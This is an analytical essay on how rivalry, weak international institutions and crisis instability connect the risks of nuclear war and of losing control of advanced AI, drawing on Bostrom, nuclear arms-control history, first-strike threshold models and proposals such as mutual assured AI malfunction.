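In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a single weakness in the world order underlies many technological dangers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade.

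The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing even the crimes that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to act together, particularly when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have widely differing motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

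In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life, and ten more years of study could have settled the matter. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not, since no authority could have held both sides back. An AI developer that doubts its system's safety but fears that a rival won't wait is in much the same position.

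Stronger global governance would not help if everyone made the same mistake. If the calculations had wrongly ruled out a fire, a world authority would have approved the test too. Bostrom puts such accidents in a separate category, because even perfectly coordinated leaders would proceed. Part of the risk of losing control of AI is of this kind, such as the 5 per cent chance of disaster in the worked race when both sides are careful. To prevent misuse, each state would have to police its own population, and global governance would matter mainly for states that refused. Strong global governance alone would therefore reduce the risk of nuclear war more than the risk from AI.

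Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His best historical evidence is the Cold War, when both sides accepted that the danger was real but achieved only limited disarmament, even though getting rid of most nuclear weapons could have saved over ten trillion dollars. But the world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk by more than four-fifths since their peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986, without any world authority. Evidently, states can do a good deal about a shared danger without leaving the semi-anarchic condition, if they have enough time.

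### What nuclear institutions have achieved

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international body control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them discuss why the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

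The order of the steps also created a commitment problem. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. If it had then refused to give them up, the Soviet Union would have abandoned its own programme for nothing. Until the new body existed, nobody could enforce the promises needed to create it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required much less of the great powers. Five states could keep their nuclear weapons in return for promising to pursue disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and they gained access to civilian nuclear technology. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.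 If that is right, a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would be.

Only nine states now have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom credits partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation. It is hard to know how much these efforts helped. A state that never wanted the bomb gives up little by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so members would have built fewer weapons than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. Verification failed in Iraq, a member that accepted inspections, because inspectors learned the extent of its secret weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. In North Korea, inspectors noticed discrepancies in the country's declarations in 1992, but enforcement failed. Nobody forced it to comply, and it announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

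The NPT reduces the number of governments that could start a nuclear war, but it does not cap the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals, which could do the most damage. Its members also struggle to agree. Their review conference in May 2026 deadlocked over Iran, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each deadlocked over a single regional issue. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, describes continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. These deadlocks are less damaging than they sound, because the treaty and its inspections continue even when a conference fails to agree.

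New START limited the two largest nuclear arsenals to 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers each, according to *No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ With Russia on Maintaining New START Limits*. Russia suspended its implementation of the treaty in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. No authority could compel it to resume. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to observe the main limits for a year after the treaty expired. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but that his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

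Six days later Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, an American arms control official, has denied that the two countries have even a gentlemen's agreement to do so. The United States wants a new treaty that also covers China's weapons and Russia's short-range ones, in which Russia has a large advantage.

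An informal limit is fragile because each side needs to know that the other is keeping it. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on the missile inside. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that Russia could quickly add warheads to its missiles if the United States abandoned the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* predicts that without an agreement, the two sides will have fewer ways to see what the other is doing and will plan for the worst.

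Negotiators had made little progress by the end of the year. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). At their Shenzhen meeting in November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The most hopeful sign was that Xi Jinping's statement did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

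### International bodies for AI

AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. Governments have created several newer bodies, mainly to share knowledge and hold discussions:

| Body | What it does | Limits of its power |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent International Scientific Panel on AI**, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025 | Forty experts assess the research on AI's risks and benefits | It does not prescribe policy, and military AI is outside its remit |
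| **Global Dialogue on AI Governance**, which the same resolution created | Governments, companies and others meet to discuss policy | It cannot make binding rules |
| **AI summits**, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 | Governments issue declarations and companies make safety commitments | Both are voluntary |
| **International network of AI safety institutes**, which began work in 2024 | Government institutes compare ways of testing AI models | Members depend on national law or company consent for access, and China was not a founding member |

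None of these bodies gives one government the right to inspect another's AI projects, and none can punish a government for breaking a promise. They could still help in a case like the worked race at *e* = 0.4, where both sides prefer care and mainly need reassurance. A scientific panel might also persuade leaders that the danger is real, which could make them more careful even without a treaty. But if a government wants to rush no matter what its rival does, more meetings and better reports will not be enough to stop it.

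Bostrom warns against waiting until a danger is obvious before building institutions to deal with it. Governments need time to understand the problem, negotiate and set up a system of control, and by the time a reluctant state agrees, another may have changed its mind. It took 23 years to get from Hiroshima to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an agreement on AI might have to come much faster.

### Could anyone verify a limit on AI?

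Computing power is the most promising thing to count. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. A treaty could require governments to register the chips, let inspectors visit data centres and limit the computing power used to train any one model. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz describes, argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, thinks verification could become no harder than it was for nuclear weapons if governments focused on chips and developed the methods and institutions in advance. This is a judgement about what might work, based on the successes and failures of nuclear arms control, and no such system has yet been shown to work for AI.

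Chips are nevertheless harder to control than uranium. They aren't radioactive, so a secret data centre would be harder to detect than a secret store of nuclear material. A thief can copy a trained model without taking any chips, whereas a stolen bomb design is little use without the material to build it. Counting chips also shows only how much computing a country could do, so inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing. And a fixed limit on computing power becomes less strict as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less of it.

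Governments controlled nuclear technology from the beginning, but private companies lead in AI, so governments that signed an AI treaty would also need laws to bind their companies. Inspectors would also see commercial secrets that a rival state might want for its own AI programme. Japan faced a similar problem in 1904, when it could not prove its strength without revealing its plans. Hatz describes Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust. An AI inspection agreement may therefore require some trust between states that need inspections because they distrust each other.

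AI's civilian uses also make it harder to control by treaty than nuclear technology. A country can run nuclear power stations while inspectors check that it does not divert the fuel to weapons, but the same AI chips, and often the same model, can serve a hospital or an army. According to Hatz's review, Hickey concludes from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles that rivals need clear ways to tell permitted systems from restricted ones. A limit on AI would also cost ordinary businesses much more than a limit on warheads does, so more people would oppose it.

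But civilian uses of AI could also help an agreement, because states can be offered them in return for restraint, as they were offered peaceful nuclear technology in the NPT. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, participating states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to states that stay out. The danger is that outsiders would see a club of rich countries much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

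Many of the writers Hatz reviews doubt that an "IAEA for AI" could simply copy the IAEA. They add that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and that governments have not agreed on its dangers as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz still finds the comparison useful because knowing why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself instructive. Governments would first have to agree on what to count for AI, whereas warheads are difficult to count only because governments hide them.

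### Are weak institutions a separate cause?

Rivalry may be why institutions are weak. The United States broke off strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and China abandoned nuclear talks with the United States after one meeting because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The deepest cuts in nuclear weapons came when the Cold War was ending or over. If governments build institutions only when they already get on well, treaties may reflect good relations and do little themselves to reduce danger.

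The history does not fully fit this explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT during the Cold War, when they were bitter rivals. In 2026 relations between Washington and Beijing improved, but no treaty followed. In Fearon's model, a war can start even if neither side is greedy or misunderstands the other, because nobody can enforce a bargain between them. Such a war requires a dispute, but not the fear and hostility people usually mean by rivalry.

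In the worked race, the usefulness of an institution depends on how strong the rivalry is. At *e* = 0.2, both sides are careful without one. At *e* = 0.6, it has to impose an expected penalty of more than 0.039 to keep an agreement stable. At *e* = 1, where each side considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the penalty has to exceed 0.165, more than four times as much. Enemies need a stronger institution than mild rivals do, but are less willing to submit to one. Institutions are likely to help most between these extremes, when rivals don't trust each other's promises but would still accept inspectors.

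Weak institutions are partly a separate cause from rivalry between states, because strengthening them would reduce the danger even if the rivalry continued. But ending the rivalry would leave institutions less to do, so some of the risk is attributable to both causes.

### The dangers of strong institutions

An institution strong enough to restrain great powers could itself cause a catastrophe. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest took control of it, the rulers might never allow an alternative, and no outside power could oppose them. That would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. A world government would also be further from the people it ruled than national governments, so it might seem less legitimate and drift from the public interest.

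A mistaken policy would also do more damage if it applied everywhere. A world authority might approve an unsafe AI system that a more cautious country would have rejected, or ban research that would have made AI safer.

These objections are much stronger against a world government than against an inspectorate. Bostrom notes that his argument for being able to solve the most dangerous disputes between states gives no reason to make them cooperate on everything else. A body that counted chips and published the results would have little power to abuse, but it also couldn't do much to stop a determined cheat. It would have to rely on its members to impose penalties, and they might refuse, as they did over North Korea. A body that could coerce states itself would solve that problem, but it would be far more dangerous in the wrong hands.

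Under Bostrom's hypothesis, one superpower could in theory take the place of a shared institution if it became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Its rivals, however, are arming to prevent such dominance, and an attempt to achieve it could start the war it was meant to avert.

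## How crises push rivals to act first

Two governments that would both prefer peace may still go to war in a crisis if each thinks attacking is safer than waiting. The economist Thomas Schelling compared them to an armed householder and the armed burglar he surprises. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, or that the other expects him to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether small fears could multiply in this way even between two rational opponents who understood their predicament.

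### The threshold for striking first

Suppose a government expects to lose L1 if it strikes first and L2 if its rival does, and counts peace as no loss. L1 is large because the rival would retaliate with whatever weapons survived. If the rival will attack with probability *p*, the government's expected loss from waiting is *p* × L2. Striking first is the smaller loss when *p* × L2 > L1, or *p* > L1/L2.

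With illustrative losses of 60 and 100, the threshold is 0.6, so the government should wait unless it thinks the probability of an attack is higher than 0.6. If more accurate missiles, or AI that could find submarines, allowed it to destroy more of the rival's weapons at the outset, L1 might fall to 20 and the threshold to 0.2. The government would then have reason to strike first if it put the probability of an attack between 0.2 and 0.6, where before it should have waited, even though neither side had become more hostile.

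Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, derived a more general version of this threshold and called it the "critical risk". In his version peace can also be costly, for example if a government is losing a limited war or its allies are deserting it. If it expects to lose L0 by waiting even when nobody attacks, the threshold becomes (L1 − L0)/(L2 − L0):

| Situation | L0 | L1 | L2 | Threshold |
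|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace costs nothing | 0 | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| A first strike disarms the rival more fully | 0 | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| The government is losing ground in peacetime | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0.33 |
| Striking first has no advantage | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

If L0 were greater than L1, the government would do better to strike even if it were certain that its rival would never attack. With a threshold of 1, it would have no reason to strike first even if it were certain that its rival would attack. Ellsberg thought the United States should push the Soviet threshold towards 1 by putting American weapons where a surprise attack could not destroy them, such as on submarines.

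He used the same reasoning to criticise a plan to station missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. The Soviet Union could have destroyed them without warning, so they would have added little to America's ability to retaliate, but they would have made an American first strike more damaging. The Soviet threshold for striking first would have fallen, and Soviet leaders would have had more reason to expect an attack, so the added missiles could have made the United States less safe.

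### How fear multiplies

A government that knows its rival's threshold is low has to worry about the rival's fears as well as its aims. Suppose each side thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other will attack for no good reason. Each also thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other's forces are so secure that it would never strike first out of fear. If they are not that secure, each thinks the other's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

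If both sides are equally afraid and reason in the same way, *p* must equal 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5*p*, which makes it about 9.5 per cent, almost double the original figure, because each side fears the other's fear. If each thinks the other's forces are only 20 per cent likely to be secure, *p* rises to 21 per cent, and a government with a threshold of 0.2 should attack. Ellsberg likewise suggested that this interaction matters most when both thresholds are low.

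Warning systems can make the problem worse. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) points out that such a system can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or a plane for a seagull. On a fixed budget, making one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

How strongly an alarm suggests a real attack also depends on how likely leaders thought an attack was before it sounded. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in a thousand. If attacks come on one day in 100,000, the chance that an alarm is real is only about 1 per cent. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack on any day might be one in a thousand, it rises to about 50 per cent, which is below a threshold of 0.6 but far above one of 0.2.

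### Cuba, October 1962

On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He and his advisers debated in secret for six days before he announced a naval blockade. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted air strikes followed by an invasion. They did not know that about 40,000 Soviet troops were on the island, several times the American estimate, or that those troops had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invading army.

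The most dangerous day was 27 October. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot, and Kennedy chose not to retaliate at once. In the Atlantic, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its crew were suffering in extreme heat, had lost contact with Moscow and could not tell whether war had begun.

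Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ended the crisis the next day with a bargain. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Those missiles were the exposed kind that Ellsberg had warned against.

Vadim Orlov, an officer on B-59, said decades later that the captain had ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, and that a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, had helped to calm him. Other veterans of the flotilla doubted this account, and historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing. Some historians of the crisis emphasise that both leaders were determined to avoid war, while others emphasise how much was happening without their knowledge. Both descriptions may be right, since Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to look for a way to avoid war, while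 the submarine's crew had to interpret the explosions as they happened.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow. A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, so he had only minutes to advise his superiors and leave them time to decide how to respond.

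Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar, which could pick up missiles only later in their flight, detected nothing. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

An alarm was especially dangerous then. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to station missiles in West Germany that Soviet leaders feared could reach their command posts within minutes. Still, Petrov could not have launched anything himself. He prevented a nuclear war only if his superiors would have believed the satellite warning and Soviet leaders would have fired before radar confirmed an attack. Sceptics think the leaders would have waited.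 Nobody can settle the matter, but the Soviet Union should not have had to rely on Petrov's judgement as a safeguard.

Six weeks later NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that Soviet leaders may really have feared an attack. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that they never thought an attack was imminent. If he is right, the two sides were further from nuclear war than the review implied, even in one of the worst years of the Cold War.

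### Does deterrence make leaders cautious?

These crises ended peacefully, and many strategists think nuclear weapons were the reason. If both sides can retaliate after any attack, L1 is almost as large as L2 and the threshold is close to 1. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr acknowledges that both superpowers experimented with first-strike weapons and plans, but says their senior leaders always recognised that large-scale nuclear strikes would be futile. The Cuban missile crisis supports his view. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962, yet Kennedy had good reason to fear even the few Soviet weapons that might survive an American attack.

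Karl Mueller, a political scientist who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), finds strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Leaders decide to fight, and deterrence can influence that decision.

This is a good argument against treating every false alarm as a near-war. But the nuclear record is short. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, there would still have been a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. Leaders' caution also helps little when a submarine captain has a nuclear torpedo and cannot reach them. And leaders who rely on their opponent's caution may take greater risks at the start of a dispute, as Khrushchev did when he sent the missiles to Cuba.

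### Attacking a rival's AI project

A government could strike first at a rival's AI project to keep the rival from becoming too strong later, even if it expected no attack. Such a strike would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, because a pre-emptive strike responds to an attack that seems imminent.

The inequality still applies if L1 is the loss from attacking the project, L2 the loss from permanent inferiority, and *p* the chance that the rival will otherwise gain a decisive lead and use it. But if the attack succeeds only with probability *s*, it is worth making only when *p* is greater than L1/(*s* × L2). With L1 at 20 and L2 at 100, the threshold is 0.2 for an attack that is sure to work and 0.4 for one that works half the time. With these losses, an attack whose chance of success is below one in five is never worthwhile.

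Mueller describes three ways to deter such attacks, and each changes one of these quantities. Hiding, hardening and dispersing data centres makes success less likely. Threatening to retaliate raises what the attacker stands to lose. Openness or an agreement to share technology can persuade a rival that it has less to fear. But he warns that defences deter little if an attacker has almost nothing to lose by trying. Sabotage is therefore a more likely first move than a missile strike, because cyberattacks can be cheap and the victim may not know whom to punish.

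War over AI may still be improbable in absolute terms, as Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They think a state with AGI would be more likely to start a preventive war to keep its monopoly than a state without AGI would be to start one to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. This makes sense if the state with AGI expects its advantage to reduce its losses in a war. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States develop AGI first and then copy its work, in which case an attack would only deprive them of something to copy.

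*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, nevertheless recommends that American officials rehearse when and how they might try to block a Chinese AGI project. Data centres have already become targets in war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, although as part of a wider conflict and not to stop an AI project.

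### The Manhattan Trap

The risk of provoking an attack is one reason not to race to build superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the proposal that the United States should build it before China does, through a national programme like the Manhattan Project. The paper accepts two of the proposal's assumptions for the sake of argument: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might risk a limited attack with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear ones.

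China might not attack a US superintelligence project if it didn't realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could conceal such large data centres and their energy use. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but the race would then have to be very close, and the United States would not have the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety. The United States also gains little by racing if China can steal the research, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

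A government can also act first by completing a system before it is safe. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who believe that if they build superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance they will lose control of it, putting human survival at risk. The leaders also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which they would consider just as disastrous as losing control. L1 is then a tenth of L2, so the threshold is 0.1. Since *p* is 0.2, they go ahead.

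Katzke and Futerman think the two countries can escape this because both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. They call the situation a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt in the worked race. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. If racing alone is worth 2 and being left behind is worth 0, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine. Even very imperfect inspections could therefore give each state enough confidence to hold back.

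That conclusion depends on the payoffs. In the worked race at *e* = 0.4, each side would hold back only if it thought its rival was more than 40 per cent likely to do the same, and at *e* = 0.6 it would race however much it trusted its rival. Katzke and Futerman assume racing is so dangerous that a state would regret it even if nobody raced against it. They give good reasons, but leaders who thought the risks small or the prize enormous would not be in a trust dilemma.

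### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that the threat of sabotage could prevent a race. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under their proposal, no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project. Rivals might first secretly corrupt a training run and, if that failed, destroy the data centres. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr responded to the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mazarr has since developed an alternative.

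Mazarr's main objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. In terms of the inequality, nuclear stability needs a high threshold, but a threat to attack an AI project is believable only if the threshold is low. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons. And if one side reached superintelligence before the other attacked, it might be able to stop the attack.

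To make the threat, a government would also have to decide how capable to let a rival's system become before attacking it, and AI progress may not provide such a red line. The government might start a war over an ordinary commercial model if it set the limit too low, or act too late if it set the limit too high. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

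Even a clear red line would be of little use if nobody could tell when a rival had crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. They could also miss a real breakthrough, because better algorithms leave fewer visible traces than new data centres. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Closer spying might help, but the secrets that reveal a rival's progress can also help the spy's own country catch up.

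Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about monitoring because they think a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres. The two positions are partly compatible, since satellites may show that a country has the means to build superintelligence without showing how close it is to doing so. That could be enough to enforce a ban on very large projects, but MAIM depends on knowing when a permitted project has become intolerable.

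Escalation is the remaining problem. MAIM's supporters imagine responses escalating in steps from covert sabotage to physical attack, with each side knowing roughly what to expect. AI Frontiers describes how this could break down. If one government thinks its rival is about to attack its AI project, it has a reason to attack first, and the rival can work this out too. This is the reciprocal fear Schelling described, applied to data centres instead of missile silos. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang support better communication and agreed ways to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones, and both would help. But rivals who could agree on this much might also be able to agree on limits that did not rely on sabotage.

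Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and that they make their own harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Resilience would make war less likely by making attacks less likely to succeed, but defences against sabotage would protect a reckless AI project as effectively as a careful one.

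### Minutes and months

A missile launch is visible and leaves leaders minutes to respond, whereas a lead in AI grows over months and is hard to measure. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that superintelligence has no threshold at which a country one week ahead automatically becomes supreme. The advantage depends on the size of the lead. Leaders should therefore have time to consult experts, question the evidence and talk to the other side, none of which Petrov could do. Mazarr expects progress to be uneven as well as gradual, so there may never be a single moment when waiting becomes fatal.

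But a slow crisis also gives a mistake more time to do damage. In 1983, radar could have exposed the false alarm within minutes. No comparable test could show that a rival was not about to achieve superintelligence, so a false suspicion might last for months while both sides prepared for the worst. For this reason, Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers the long period of ambiguity before AGI more dangerous than its arrival, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, replies in effect that speed is also dangerous, because hurried competitors neglect safety and security. Kreps's remedy also depends on openness, which governments are least likely to offer when they think they are racing for their survival.

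Fearon's view that nuclear deterrents would survive AGI is another reason for calm, because it implies a smaller L2. If L2 were 40 instead of 100 and L1 stayed at 20, the threshold for an attack that was sure to work would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. If he is right, attacking an AI project would also be more dangerous, because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Leaders may not share his confidence, though. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on its response to AGI. Those who thought the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Real officials might be more careful than people in an exercise, but even with nothing at stake, these participants thought there was too little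 time for the ordinary checks.

Crisis instability affects the two risks unequally. A nuclear war that began with an attack on a data centre would count as a nuclear catastrophe, and the attack might have delayed a dangerous AI system. The pressure to act first raises the risk of losing control of AI mainly when it leads a government or company to finish or use a system before anyone knows whether it is safe.

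## How one catastrophe can cause, delay or rule out the other

Rivalry, weak institutions and unstable crises can each raise both risks at once. Direct links between the two risks also produce correlation, and treating a shared cause removes only the part of the correlation that comes from that cause. Suppose Reichenbach's theatre troupe has found a safe restaurant, so that each actor has a 10 per cent chance of being ill on any night, for unrelated reasons. But whenever the leading man is ill, he has a 50 per cent chance of infecting the leading lady. Both are then ill on 5.5 per cent of nights. If their illnesses were just as frequent but independent, they would coincide on about 1.5 per cent of nights. Better food cannot reduce this difference, so the troupe would have to keep him away from her when he is ill.

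The direct links between AI and nuclear war depend partly on politics, since a government worries much less if a friend can use AI to find its submarines than if an enemy can. But as long as rivals keep missiles ready to fire, a faulty warning could start a war even while relations are improving.

### AI that finds hidden weapons

Most nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack would do so because they are hard to find. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI could change this by locating submarines and missiles from intelligence data. Fast autonomous weapons might also destroy command posts before anyone could respond. Drones could do a great deal of damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim used force to stop them. A government that believed, even mistakenly, that a rival could find its weapons might be more likely to treat ambiguous signs as an attack.

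Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, replies that countermeasures would preserve deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and bomber at nearly the same moment, using a plan that nobody could rehearse in full. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 200 targets and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per target it rises to 82 per cent, which still leaves almost one chance in five that something survives to retaliate. Even near-perfect accuracy may therefore not be enough. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that even a low probability that one weapon survives could deter an attack.

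The defender can also make a disarming strike harder. Fearon suggests decoys, random movements and command systems with no connection to outside networks. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal. Missile defence would not rule out retaliation either, because a bomb can arrive by other means. Russia has developed a nuclear-armed torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

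His argument is weaker if all the weapons can fail for the same reason. A cyberattack that cut every launcher off from its commanders would make the calculation above irrelevant, because the 200 outcomes would no longer be independent. Fearon answers that such a failure would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned.

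Countermeasures also take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class missile submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce. The leading country could then build the means for a first strike faster than others could build protection against it. Fearon's point about factories also applies to the attacker, who needs new sensors and missiles as well as good ideas. But if AI speeds up only one side's factories, the delay mainly hurts the other side.

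Fearon has the stronger argument about a planned attack, because a leader would have to risk whole cities on an untested plan. He is less reassuring about crises. He accepts that AI might somewhat improve a first strike's chances of success, that efforts to restore deterrence could themselves be dangerous, and that each side's fear of the other could grow in a confrontation. An improvement too small to tempt a leader in peacetime could still make one more willing to strike first in a crisis.

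A government may also automate its nuclear arsenal because it fears losing it in an attack. Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, expects that the more confident nuclear-armed states are that they could retaliate, the less often they will use AI in dangerous ways. If he is right, making submarines quieter, and so harder to find, would make hasty automation less likely as well as protect against attack.

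### Warnings, advice and speed

Governments have mostly ruled out letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in such decisions (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment of this kind, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

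These promises don't cover what the human sees before deciding. AI could interpret the satellite images, estimate the chance that an alarm is real and draw up the list of responses. In 1983 Petrov distrusted a warning system partly because it was new. An officer who had watched an AI system be right a thousand times might not have doubted it. Specialists call this automation bias, and Horowitz thinks it may decline as people gain experience with AI.

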